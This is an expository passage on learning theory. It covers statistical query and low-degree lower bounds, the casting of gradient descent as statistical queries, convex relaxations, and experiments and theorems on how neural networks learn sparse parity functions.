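Brennan and colleagues used this method to connect two ways of proving that a statistical problem is hard. The second considers *low-degree tests*, which compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold. Counting the edges of a graph is a test of degree 1, and counting triangles is one of degree 3, because each triangle is a product of three edge variables. A polynomial counts as a good test if its average on the planted data differs from its average on the reference data by at least its standard deviation under the reference.

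The degree stands in for running time. A polynomial of constant degree has polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. Conversely, *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) states the informal hypothesis that, for natural statistical problems, polynomials of degree $O(\log n)$ are at least as powerful as all polynomial-time algorithms. For the planted clique, low-degree tests stop working at the same threshold as the known polynomial-time algorithms. If the clique size $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$ by some power of $n$, counting edges is enough to detect the clique. If it grows more slowly by some power of $n$, every polynomial of degree well below $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ fails to detect it.

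The equivalence concerns polynomials in $m$ samples in which each term combines at most $s$ samples and at most $c$ entries from each. If an algorithm solves a decision problem with far fewer than $2^{s/2}$ queries to VSTAT($m/3$), there is usually a good polynomial test that uses about $ms$ samples. Conversely, a good polynomial test on $m$ samples usually implies that the statistical dimension is at most $2^{O(s)}$ when $t$ is about $m$. This accuracy matters because many problems are hard with $m$ samples and easy with $m^{1.1}$. Translating a polynomial into queries term by term would lose much more, since the errors in the queries can add up.

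The two methods agree because both study the same random quantity. Draw two of the alternative distributions at random, and let $X = \mathbb{E}_D[g_ug_v]$ be their correlation, with its sign. The statistical dimension measures how large $|X|$ is on average within an unlikely set of pairs. For polynomials, the squared advantage of the best test is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{s}\binom mj\,\mathbb{E}\big[X_c^{\,j}\big],$$

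where $X_c$ is the part of $X$ that comes from polynomials in at most $c$ entries. Both become large when $X$ is large too often.

Brennan and colleagues identified two kinds of problem for which the equivalence fails:

- A query may be too hard to compute. Let each sample be a batch of $10n$ equations modulo 2 with three unknowns each, and let the task be to tell random equations from equations that a hidden assignment satisfies 99% of the time. The single query "does any assignment satisfy 99% of this batch?" solves the problem, even with VSTAT(4). However, nobody knows how to evaluate it in polynomial time, and no low-degree polynomial approximates it.
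- A polynomial may combine many samples. Gaussian elimination on $n$ linear equations modulo a prime $p$ can be written as a polynomial in all $n$ samples, but a query algorithm needs about $p^n$ queries.

The theorem shows that it can fail only in these ways. In two broad families of problems, neither failure can occur under the extra condition that no test on just $s$ samples has an advantage as large as $2^s$. The first family consists of problems with added noise, where each entry of a sample is replaced with a random one at some rate and the entries are independent under the reference distribution. A constant rate is enough if $c$ is about $\log m$. In the second family, the entries are independent under every distribution in the problem, and they are either ±1 bits or Gaussian variables that differ only in their averages. This family includes many of the standard models in high-dimensional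 statistics, including the search for a weak signal in a large noisy table of numbers.

Researchers still use the equivalence to derive one kind of bound from the other. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) proves a lower bound for statistical queries and uses it to derive one for low-degree tests. *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (2025) links both kinds of bound to a hardness criterion from statistical physics, and *Information-Computation Gaps in Quantum Learning via Low-Degree Likelihood* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for noisy measurements of quantum states.

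It is now less clear what a low-degree bound implies about all efficient algorithms. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if low-degree polynomials fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem, then every polynomial-time test fails once the data contain some random noise. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved this with a family of random graphs in which every small group of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so every polynomial of degree up to a fixed power of $\log n$ has an advantage of zero. Yet a simple test detects the structure in time proportional to the size of the graph, even after a small constant fraction of the edges are randomly replaced. The test multiplies entries from a small part of the graph's table of edges to build a larger table, then computes the rank of that table modulo 2 by Gaussian elimination.

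The equivalence still holds as a theorem about two restricted kinds of algorithm, but the result affects what can be inferred from it about all algorithms. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) accordingly presents its low-degree bounds as proved limits on polynomial tests, and bases any claim about all polynomial-time tests on a separate working hypothesis.

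## Writing gradient descent as statistical queries (2006–2018)

Gradient descent fits the statistical query model almost directly, because a gradient is an average over examples. To apply the lower bounds, one has to count the queries in a training run and decide what tolerance they have.

### One query for each parameter

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients for single examples:

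$$\nabla L(\theta) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(g_\theta(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(g_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Entry $j$ of the population gradient is therefore the expected value of

$$\chi_j(x,y) = \frac{\partial\,\ell(g_\theta(x),y)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

which takes one example and gives one number. This is a statistical query. In the one-parameter model $g_\theta(x) = \theta x$ with squared loss, the query at $\theta = 0.6$ is $(0.6x-y)\,x$, which equals −3.6 on the example $x = 2$, $y = 3$.

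Queries must have a limited range. If every gradient entry for a single example lies between $-B$ and $B$, the learner asks for the average of $\chi_j/B$ and multiplies the answer by $B$, which gives the entry to within $\tau B$. One step of gradient descent on $N$ parameters takes $N$ queries, and $T$ steps take $TN$.

The queries at each step contain the current parameters, so they depend on all the earlier answers, which the statistical query model allows. Neither momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into the current step, nor a changing learning rate adds queries.

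Chu, Kim and colleagues used this structure to speed up training in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006). If an algorithm needs only sums over the data, each processor can add up its own share of the examples, and a final step combines the totals. They wrote ten standard methods in this "summation form", including linear regression, k-means clustering, support vector machines and a three-layer neural network. On two processors, the programs ran about 1.9 times as fast as on one. In a simulation of a 64-core chip, the neural network trained 54 times as fast. As an example of a problem that does not fit the form, they gave learning the XOR of a subset of bits, which is a parity function. They used full-batch gradient descent because single-example SGD changes the shared parameters after every example, which would keep the processors waiting for one another.

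### How accurate the gradients must be in convex problems

In a 2015 study of stochastic convex optimisation, Feldman and colleagues worked out the number of queries and the tolerance for convex losses. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is a global one. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally do not. The task is to find a point where the average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum over a $d$-dimensional region of radius $R$. The gradient for a single example has Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most $L_0$.

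The obvious method asks for each of the $d$ gradient entries separately. If every answer is off by $\tau$, the whole vector is off by

$$\sqrt{d\,\tau^2} = \tau\sqrt d.$$

Suppose the gradients have a million entries and length at most 1. With $\tau = 0.001$, the error can then have length 1, the maximum length of a gradient. Reducing it to 0.01 requires $\tau = 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to $10^{10}$ examples per query. Directly averaging the gradients of $m$ independent examples gives an expected squared error of at most $1/m$ in any number of dimensions, so 10,000 examples are typically enough for an error of 0.01 or less.

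The difference arises because a vector of length 1 can't have many large entries. If it has a million entries of equal size, each is only 0.001. STAT($\tau$) allows an error of $\tau$ in every entry at once, however small the entries are.

Rotating the coordinates can reduce this error. For example, a suitable rotation turns $(1,0,0,0)$ into $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The learner can then double each entry before the query and halve the answer, which also halves the error. In $d$ dimensions, if a vector of length 1 is spread evenly, the learner can multiply its entries by $\sqrt d$, which exactly cancels the lost factor. However, the rotation above also turns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ into $(1,0,0,0)$, so no single rotation works for every vector.

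Feldman and colleagues solve this with *Kashin's representation*, which uses $2d$ vectors $u_1,\dots,u_{2d}$ instead of $d$ coordinate directions. With twice as many vectors as dimensions, there are many ways to write a given vector $w$ as a combination $\sum_j a_ju_j$. For a suitable choice of the $u_j$, every $w$ has one in which no coefficient is larger than $K\|w\|/\sqrt{2d}$, where $K$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$. To estimate an average gradient to within a length of $\varepsilon$, the learner proceeds as follows:

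1. For each $j$, the query function computes the gradient for one example, finds its coefficient $a_j$, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{2d}/K$. The result lies between −1 and 1.
2. The learner asks for the average of this function with tolerance $\varepsilon/K$. Multiplying the answer by $K/\sqrt{2d}$ gives the average coefficient to within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2d}$.
3. It adds up the $u_j$, each multiplied by its estimated average coefficient. The $u_j$ have the property that a combination is never longer than the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The total error is therefore at most $\sqrt{2d\cdot\varepsilon^2/2d} = \varepsilon$.

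This takes $2d$ queries with a tolerance proportional to $\varepsilon$, regardless of the dimension. A simpler method rotates the coordinates at random and cuts off the rare entries that are still too large. It needs a tolerance smaller by a factor of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In both methods, each query mixes all the gradient entries of an example before averaging, which ordinary training does not do.

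The errors of successive steps could in principle add up, but in convex problems they do not. For a version of gradient descent that outputs the average of all the points it visits, Feldman and colleagues prove that the loss after $T$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac{L_0R}{\sqrt T} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the largest effect that one step's gradient error can have on the estimated change in loss between two points of the region. Each visited point contributes at most $\eta$ to the bound, and averaging the points also averages these contributions. An error of length $\varepsilon/(4R)$ in each gradient keeps $\eta$ below $\varepsilon/2$, and $4(L_0R/\varepsilon)^2$ steps bring the other term down to $\varepsilon/2$.

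Smooth or strongly convex losses can be minimized with fewer queries or a coarser tolerance. A loss is *smooth* if its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_1$, and *strongly convex* if it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\kappa$ in every direction. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Average loss | Number of queries | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | $d\,(L_0R/\varepsilon)^2$ | $\varepsilon/(L_0R)$ |
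| Convex and smooth | $d\sqrt{L_1R^2/\varepsilon}$ | $\varepsilon/(L_0R)$ |
| Strongly convex | $d\,\frac{L_0^2}{\varepsilon\kappa}\log\frac{L_0R}{\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}/L_0$ |
| Strongly convex and smooth | $d\,\frac{L_1}{\kappa}\log\frac{L_1R}{\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}/L_0$ |

In a million dimensions with $L_0 = L_1 = R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, smoothness cuts the number of queries from about $10^{10}$ to $10^7$ but leaves the tolerance at 0.01. Strong convexity with $\kappa = 0.1$ relaxes the tolerance to about 0.03, so each query needs about 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

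These values of $1/\tau^2$ match, up to constants, the number of examples that the best methods need when they use the data directly. But a single sample of that size may not be enough to answer all the queries, because each step's queries depend on earlier answers. Feldman and colleagues did not know whether any method of answering the queries could make it enough.

They also treat convex losses with values between −1 and 1 whose gradients may be arbitrarily large. The learner tracks a region that must contain a near-minimum. At each step it estimates the gradient at the region's centre of gravity and discards the side on which the loss rises, which removes at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the volume. This takes about $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries with a tolerance of about $\varepsilon/d$.

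### Limits on convex relaxations

Combining a statistical query algorithm for one problem with a query lower bound for another can prove a theorem that is not about algorithms. Statistical query algorithms can learn half-spaces in $D$ dimensions with a number of queries polynomial in $D$. Suppose a map turned every $n$-bit input into $D$ real numbers so that every parity function became a half-space. A statistical query algorithm could then learn parities with a number of queries polynomial in $D$. Kearns's lower bound makes that impossible unless $D$ is exponential in $n$. Linear classifiers on a fixed list of features therefore need exponentially many features to represent all parities, however they are trained. Feldman and colleagues note that Forster proved the same bound in 2002 by a sophisticated method that involves no algorithms, and that many considered his proof a major breakthrough.

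They apply the same reasoning to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment to $n$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of $k$ variables or negated variables. Searching through assignments is hard, so a common approach is a *convex relaxation*. It replaces the assignments with a convex region in $d$ dimensions and each clause with a convex function on that region, then minimises the average of these functions. The relaxation is useful if the minimum is at most 0 for satisfiable formulas and above some gap $\varepsilon$ for random clauses. In the original problem the corresponding gap is $2^{-k}$, because any assignment violates that fraction of random clauses on average, or one in eight when $k=3$.

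Suppose the region lies in a ball of radius 1 and the functions have gradients of length at most 1. A query algorithm could then tell satisfiable formulas from random clauses by minimising the average with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ queries of tolerance about $\varepsilon$, and checking whether the result is close to 0. But the lower bound for planted satisfiability that Feldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* applies to this task. If an odd number of each clause's $k$ terms are true under the hidden assignment, the formula is satisfiable, but any $k-1$ terms of a clause look random. Detecting the assignment then takes on the order of $q$ queries to VSTAT$\big(n^k/(\log q)^k\big)$, for any $q \ge 1$. Setting $q$ to roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ and comparing the two accuracies gives

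$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \gtrsim \Big(\frac{n}{\log d}\Big)^k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge 2^{\tilde\Omega(n\varepsilon^{2/k})},$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For 10,000 variables and clauses of three, even a relaxation with $2^{100}$ dimensions can have a gap of only about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1/8 in the original problem.

This bound applies to the relaxation itself, however it is solved, but it depends on the conditions on the gradients and the region. If the functions are only required to take values between −1 and 1, the centre-of-gravity algorithm gives the much weaker bound that $d$ is at least about $n^{k/2}\varepsilon$. The result also does not cover the standard hierarchies of linear and semidefinite programs, because query algorithms cannot generally solve those to the accuracy that the available clauses would allow.

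### What a lower bound implies about a training run

In a neural network, accurate gradients do not guarantee a low loss, because the loss is not convex. The lower bound for parity functions shows something stronger: for any network, some errors within the tolerance make training useless. The network can be of any kind, with any initial parameters, loss function and learning rates. Suppose that it trains for $T$ steps, that the gradient entries for single examples lie between −1 and 1, and that

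$$\frac{TN}{\tau^2} < 2^n.$$

Then there is a parity function on $n$ bits, and a sequence of gradients whose entries are all within $\tau$ of the true population values for that function, such that the trained network does little better than guessing. (If $TN/\tau^2$ is only just below $2^n$, "little better" can still be a noticeable margin. It becomes negligible once many parities are left.)

The proof is the earlier one for parities, in which the oracle answers every query with $\mathbb{E}[a]$. In a training run, this answer is the gradient the network would get if every label were a coin toss, so the network trains exactly as it would on random labels. For each gradient entry, the coin-toss value is off by more than $\tau$ for fewer than $1/\tau^2$ parities, so the whole run can distinguish fewer than $TN/\tau^2$ parities from random labels.

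A network with a million parameters that trains for 100,000 steps makes $10^{11}$ queries. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query exposes fewer than a million parities, so the whole run exposes fewer than $10^{17}$. There are $2^{56} \approx 7\times10^{16}$ parities on 56 bits and $2^{57} \approx 1.4\times10^{17}$ on 57, so the bound takes effect at 57 bits. At that length, at least $4\times10^{16}$ parities are still possible after training. By Parseval's identity, the network's accuracy on at least one of them exceeds 1/2 by less than three in a billion.

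| Parameters | Steps | Tolerance | Bound takes effect at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^5$ | $10^{-3}$ | 57 bits |
| $10^6$ | $10^5$ | $10^{-6}$ | 77 bits |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^7$ | $10^{-3}$ | 84 bits |

Making the network a million times larger and training it a hundred times longer adds only 27 bits to the parity length at which the proof starts to apply, since the number of parities doubles with every bit. Training may well fail on much shorter parities.

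The target that defeats the network may depend on the network. No single parity function defeats every network, because someone could build that function into a network's initial parameters. But a network designed without knowledge of the target is unlikely to learn it. At 67 bits, the run in the example exposes fewer than 0.07% of the parities, so the oracle can defeat the network more than 99.9% of the time if the parity is picked at random. Fairly small networks can compute parities, so the failure does not come from the network being too small to represent the target.

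The theorem proves that harmful errors within the tolerance exist, but not that a computer's rounding or a random batch of examples would produce them. Estimating all $10^{11}$ entries in the example to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about 58 million fresh examples at each step. Even then, the theorem shows that an accuracy of 0.001 is not enough, on its own, to prove that training will succeed, though it does not imply that training will fail. If a network of this size did learn random 67-bit parities, its success would depend on information that answers with this tolerance can hide. Whether real training preserves such information depends on the batch size and the numerical precision.

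The tolerance also has to be small compared with the gradient. If every entry of the population gradient is below 0.001 in magnitude, an oracle with $\tau = 0.001$ may answer zero every time, and the network's weights never change. Training would then fail on easy targets too, so the bound would not show that parities are especially hard.

### Gradients that barely depend on the target

A second argument starts from the exact gradient instead of an oracle. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, measured how much the population gradient changes when the target function changes. For the functions he studied, the change is so small that gradient descent follows almost the same path for every target.

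The idea is easiest to see for parities. Write the gradient for a single example as $a(x) + y\,b(x)$, where $a$ and $b$ are now vectors with $N$ entries. The population gradient for the parity $f_S$ is then $\mathbb{E}[a] + \mathbb{E}[b f_S]$. Applying Parseval's identity to each entry and adding up gives

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \big\|\mathbb{E}[b f_S]\big\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2}{2^n}.$$

The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has an average squared length, over all the targets, of $\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2/2^n$. If the gradient for each example has length at most 1, then $\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2$ is at most 1. With 100 input bits, the typical length of the target-dependent part is then at most about $10^{-15}$, the same limit as for the answer to a single query.

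The formula depends on the length of the gradient but not on the number of parameters. Suppose each population gradient may have an error of length up to 0.001. At each step, fewer than a million parities have gradients that differ from $\mathbb{E}[a]$ by more than that. A run of 100,000 steps therefore exposes fewer than $10^{11}$ parities, and the bound takes effect at 37 bits for a network of any size. When individual queries were counted, every parameter was another chance to expose the target, whereas here the whole gradient counts as one answer, but its total error must be small.

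Shamir's own result covers real-valued inputs. His targets have the form $\psi(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$, where $\psi$ repeats with period 1, $w^*$ is a hidden vector, and $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of their entries. The target is thus a wave pattern that repeats along a hidden direction. The inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian (the bell curve in $d$ dimensions), and the learner minimises the squared loss with any model $g_\theta$. If $w^*$ has length $2r$ and a random direction, then for Gaussian inputs the variance of the gradient over the choice of $w^*$ is at most about

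$$G\,e^{-c\min(d,\,r^2)}, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta\, g_\theta(x)\big\|^2,$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The proof breaks functions into waves with a Fourier transform. After weighting by the square root of the input density, the target consists almost entirely of waves close to multiples of $w^*$. Any derivative of the model has a fixed total amount of energy to distribute over all possible waves, so for a random $w^*$ very little of it overlaps with the target's. This is the continuous counterpart of the argument for parities.

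A simple case is a model $\cos(2\pi\langle w,x\rangle)$ learning the target $\cos(2\pi\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ with standard Gaussian inputs. The average squared error can be calculated exactly, and the only terms that involve both vectors are

$$-e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^*\|^2} - e^{-2\pi^2\|w+w^*\|^2}.$$

If $w$ is at distance 1 from $w^*$ and much farther from $-w^*$, these terms change the loss by about $3\times10^{-9}$ and contribute a gradient of length about $10^{-7}$. At distance 2, the gradient is about $4\times10^{-33}$. Shamir plots the loss in two dimensions for $w^* = (2,2)$. The loss has a maximum at the origin, minima at $w^*$ and $-w^*$, and no other points where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent barely moves because it starts on a very flat plateau, not because it is trapped in a bad local minimum. Scaling up the gradient would help only if its direction were computed accurately,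 which would take extreme precision.

A tiny gradient can still reveal the target if it is exact, so Shamir's second theorem allows each gradient an error of length up to $\epsilon = \beta^{1/3}$, where $\beta$ is the upper bound on the variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random target moves the gradient more than $\epsilon$ from its average with probability at most $\beta/\epsilon^2 = \epsilon$. For all other targets, the oracle can return the average. Over $p/\epsilon$ steps, the probability that any answer depends on the target is at most $p$. For a variance bound of $10^{-30}$, the allowed error is $10^{-10}$, and after a hundred million steps the output is still independent of the target with probability at least 99%.

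This theorem and the statistical query bound both rely on an oracle that hides the target, but they cover different learners. Shamir's theorem applies only to methods that use gradients of the model's squared loss. A statistical query learner may ask for the average of any bounded function of an example, so a query bound also applies to methods that never compute a gradient. Shamir left open whether his result for periodic functions extends to all such queries. His first theorem, however, describes the true gradient at any setting of the parameters, so it shows how small the signal is before any error is added, which a count of queries does not.

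## Training networks on parities: what experiments found (2017–2025)

Shamir's calculation suggests that gradient descent should fail to learn parities once the inputs are long enough, whatever network it trains. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They picked the hidden subset at random from all $n$ bits, so typically about half of the bits mattered. They used an ordinary network with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units (a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0). This was large enough, since about $1.5n$ such units can compute any parity. They trained it with the *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1-y\hat y)$, which is 0 when the output $\hat y$ has the same sign as the label $y$ and an absolute value of at least 1.

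Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew. At about 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing.

The reason is again that only a tiny part of the population gradient depends on the target. By their theorem, the length of that part at 30 bits is typically at most about $G/33{,}000$, where $G$ is the typical length of the gradient of the network's output for one example. The sampling error of an average over $b$ examples is on the order of $G/\sqrt b$, which is larger than the target-dependent part unless training uses roughly a billion examples, about as many as there are different 30-bit inputs.

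The query bound does not apply at 30 bits. The network there has 9,601 parameters, and with 100,000 steps and a tolerance of 0.001 the bound would take effect only at 50 bits. Experiments can therefore find failures that the theorem does not cover, but each one tests only one network and one way of training it. The theorem covers every network and assumes that an adversary chooses the gradient errors. Slow learning and failure to learn also look the same after a fixed number of steps. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon point out that the 2017 results do not prove that SGD cannot learn parities, and they construct a network with special initial weights that learns parities with SGD.

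Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a parity into an image task. Each input consisted of $k$ small pictures of a line, and the label was whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. A network trained only on this label learned much more slowly than one that also received the slope of each line as a label. For larger $k$, the first network made no progress in 20,000 steps, while the second trained for only 2,500.

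### The query bound for parities of a few bits

If the hidden subset contains only $k$ of the $n$ bits, there are $\binom nk$ candidates instead of $2^n$. The proof for all parities carries over, so to guarantee an error below 1/4 a learner needs more than

$$\left(\binom nk - 1\right)\tau^2$$

queries. For fixed $k$ and $\tau$, this grows like $n^k$.

With $n = 50$ there are 19,600 subsets of 3 bits and about $10^{10}$ subsets of 10 bits. At a tolerance of 0.1, which corresponds to about a hundred examples per query, the learner needs about 200 queries for $k = 3$ and about 100 million for $k = 10$. A network with 10 hidden units has 520 parameters on 50 bits, so each gradient step makes 520 queries. One step therefore makes more queries than $k = 3$ requires, while $k = 10$ would take about 200,000 steps. At a tolerance of 0.001, the bound falls below one query for $k = 3$ and to about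 10,000 for $k = 10$.

Learning a parity on 3 of 50 bits, even in one step, is therefore compatible with the bound. Measuring how quickly the number of training steps grows with $n$ and $k$ is more informative.

A few noise-free examples contain enough information to identify any parity. For a parity on 3 of 50 bits, 25 examples identify the subset with a probability above 99.9%, if the learner checks all 19,600 possible subsets.

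### Long plateaus and sudden success

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, measured this growth and trained about 100 million networks in the process. Their main experiments covered 15 kinds of network:

- ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units
- single neurons whose output follows a zigzag, a polynomial or a sine wave
- a *PolyNet*, which multiplies $k$ weighted sums of the input bits.

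They combined these with input lengths of 10, 20 and 30, subsets of 2, 3 and 4 bits, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random initial weights and three loss functions. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led 20% or more of 25 runs to 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. Up to four runs in five could fail under this criterion, but training was very reliable with large enough batches. Networks with only $k$ hidden units, just enough to represent the parity, needed batches of at least 16, as did a small Transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. The Transformer also needed Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

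On most training curves, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. But it fell steadily from the start for networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that compute a $k$-th power.

Barak and colleagues measured how training time scales by running 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of $n$ (10 to 40) and $k$ (2 to 8), with a batch size of 32. On short inputs, the median number of steps grew like $n^{\alpha k}$ for a small constant $\alpha$, so the exponent was proportional to $k$, as it is in the query bound. The exponent increased on longer inputs, so the experiments give no reason to expect such close agreement with the bound at large $n$ with the same training method.

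Several observations contradict the idea that a network finds the subset by luck, with each random step acting as a new guess. Random guessing would be most likely to succeed on the first try, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same initial weights and different examples took similar times. If training worked by guessing, extra width would allow more guesses at once and reduce the time in proportion. But in tests on 30, 40 and 50 bits with $k=3$ and up to three million hidden units, the time levelled off as width increased.

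The networks were not carrying out Gaussian elimination, which fails when some labels are wrong. When the parity depended on $k=3$ of 50 bits, a network with 100 hidden units still found those three bits with 49% of the labels wrong, though it took many more training steps.

Barak and colleagues used fresh examples in these experiments. When trained on a fixed data set with a penalty on large weights, the same kind of network could also learn from far fewer than $n^k$ examples. It first memorised its training data, and its accuracy on new inputs rose much later. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

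### The signal in the first gradient

The explanation that Barak and colleagues give starts from a single ReLU neuron whose $n$ weights are all 1. Write the input bits as $+1$ and $-1$, and use the *correlation loss* $-y\hat y$. Up to sign, the population gradient for weight $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{x_1+\dots+x_n \ge 0\}\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is not negative and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ belongs to $S$, multiplying $f_S$ by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits. If it doesn't, the product is a parity of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with shorter parities, so the gradient is larger for the hidden bits.

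For $n = 51$ and $k = 4$, the exact formulas for majority give a gradient of about 0.00115 for each of the four hidden bits and 0.00007 for each of the others. One gradient step with a tolerance of 0.0005 is therefore enough to find the hidden subset among 249,900 candidates. This is consistent with the query bound, which is below one query at that tolerance. An average over ten million examples has a typical error of about 0.0002, which is small enough to distinguish the hidden bits from the others.

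In general, the gap between hidden and irrelevant bits is on the order of $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. Barak and colleagues used this to prove that a network with about $2^k$ hidden units (up to smaller factors) learns any parity of an even number $k$ of bits, if its initial weights are random signs and its batches contain about $n^k$ examples. Their experiments also succeeded with Gaussian weights and with a batch size of 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. With small batches, the noise in one step is much larger than the signal, but over $t$ steps the signal grows in proportion to $t$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Barak and colleagues suspect that training slows down on longer inputs because the weights move, changing the gradient, before enough signal has built up.

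A simplified PolyNet shows why the accuracy stays flat while the weights improve. Its input has $k$ blocks, each containing one hidden bit, and its output is the product of one weighted sum per block. The gradient for the weight of a hidden bit is then the product of the other $k-1$ hidden-bit weights. If $k=3$ and all three of these weights start at 1, each weight $v$ follows $dv/dt = v^2$ in continuous time, so $v = 1/(1-t)$. The other weights keep their initial values of $\pm1$. With 100 bits per block, the 99 irrelevant bits add noise of typical size 10 to each sum, so the accuracy rises only when $v$ gets that large.

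| Time | Weight of each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | about 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 94% |
| 0.975 | 40 | over 99.9% |

The network's accuracy is below 51% for roughly 70% of the time, and Barak and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as the blocks get longer. In their real training runs, too, the weights of the hidden bits grew throughout the plateau.

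### An algorithm that matches the bound

The theorem of Barak and colleagues uses more examples than the query bound suggests are necessary. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, closed this gap with *sign SGD*, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient entry.

Their hidden units compute the $k$-th power of a weighted sum of the input, and their initial weights are random signs. For such a unit, the population gradient is exactly zero for irrelevant bits. Three rules then do the work:

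1. If a gradient entry is below a threshold, the algorithm treats it as zero.
2. At every step, all weights shrink by a fixed percentage, so the weights of irrelevant bits fade away.
3. For about half of the hidden units, the gradient exactly offsets this shrinkage on the $k$ hidden bits, so those weights stay at $\pm1$. In the other units every weight fades.

After on the order of $k\log n$ steps, what remains is almost exactly a network that computes the parity.

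Kou and colleagues match the bound when they count one query per parameter per example, so a network with $N$ parameters trained on $m$ examples makes $Nm$ queries. This corresponds to $TN/\tau^2$ in the earlier bound if each step uses $1/\tau^2$ examples. The table gives the growth with $n$ for fixed $k$, omitting logarithmic factors.

| | Barak and colleagues' theorem | Kou and colleagues' theorem | Lower bound |
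|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters × examples | $n^{k+2}$ | $n^k$ | $n^k$ |
| Examples | $n^{k+1}$ | $n^{k-1}$ | $n^{k-1}$ |

The lower bound on examples comes from dividing $n^k$ by the number of parameters, so it applies to networks whose width doesn't grow with $n$. A much wider network may need fewer examples. Kou and colleagues cite a method that uses only about $n$ examples, but its width and number of steps are exponential in $n$.

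The match is therefore only in the power of $n$. The logarithmic factors and those that depend on $k$ can be huge. For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, the theorem's condition on the batch size requires billions of examples per step, even if its unspecified constant is 1. Using the method also requires knowing $k$ in advance, because the hidden units compute a $k$-th power.

In practice much smaller batches were enough. Kou and colleagues ran each of three settings ten times:

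| $k$ | $n$ | Possible subsets | Hidden units | Batch size | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 12 | 64 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 16 | 560 | 48 | 256 | 97.8% |
| 4 | 20 | 4,845 | 128 | 2,048 | 96.9% |

Individual weights moved as the proof predicts, but the runs used only one input length for each $k$, so they do not show how the resources needed for training grow with $n$.

### Biased inputs

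All of this assumes that every input is equally likely. If each bit is more often $+1$ than $-1$, different parities are correlated, and the lower bound no longer holds. Suppose the bits are independent and each has mean $\mu$. Then a single bit's correlation with the label is $\mu^{k-1}$ if the bit is in the hidden subset and $\mu^{k+1}$ if it isn't.

When each bit is $+1$ with probability 90%, its mean $\mu$ is 0.8. For a parity of $k=10$ hidden bits among 50, the label's correlation is 0.134 with each hidden bit and 0.086 with each of the others. Fifty queries with a tolerance of 0.02, one per bit, are therefore enough to pick out the correct subset from about $10^{10}$ possibilities. About 38,000 examples are enough to answer all 50 queries.

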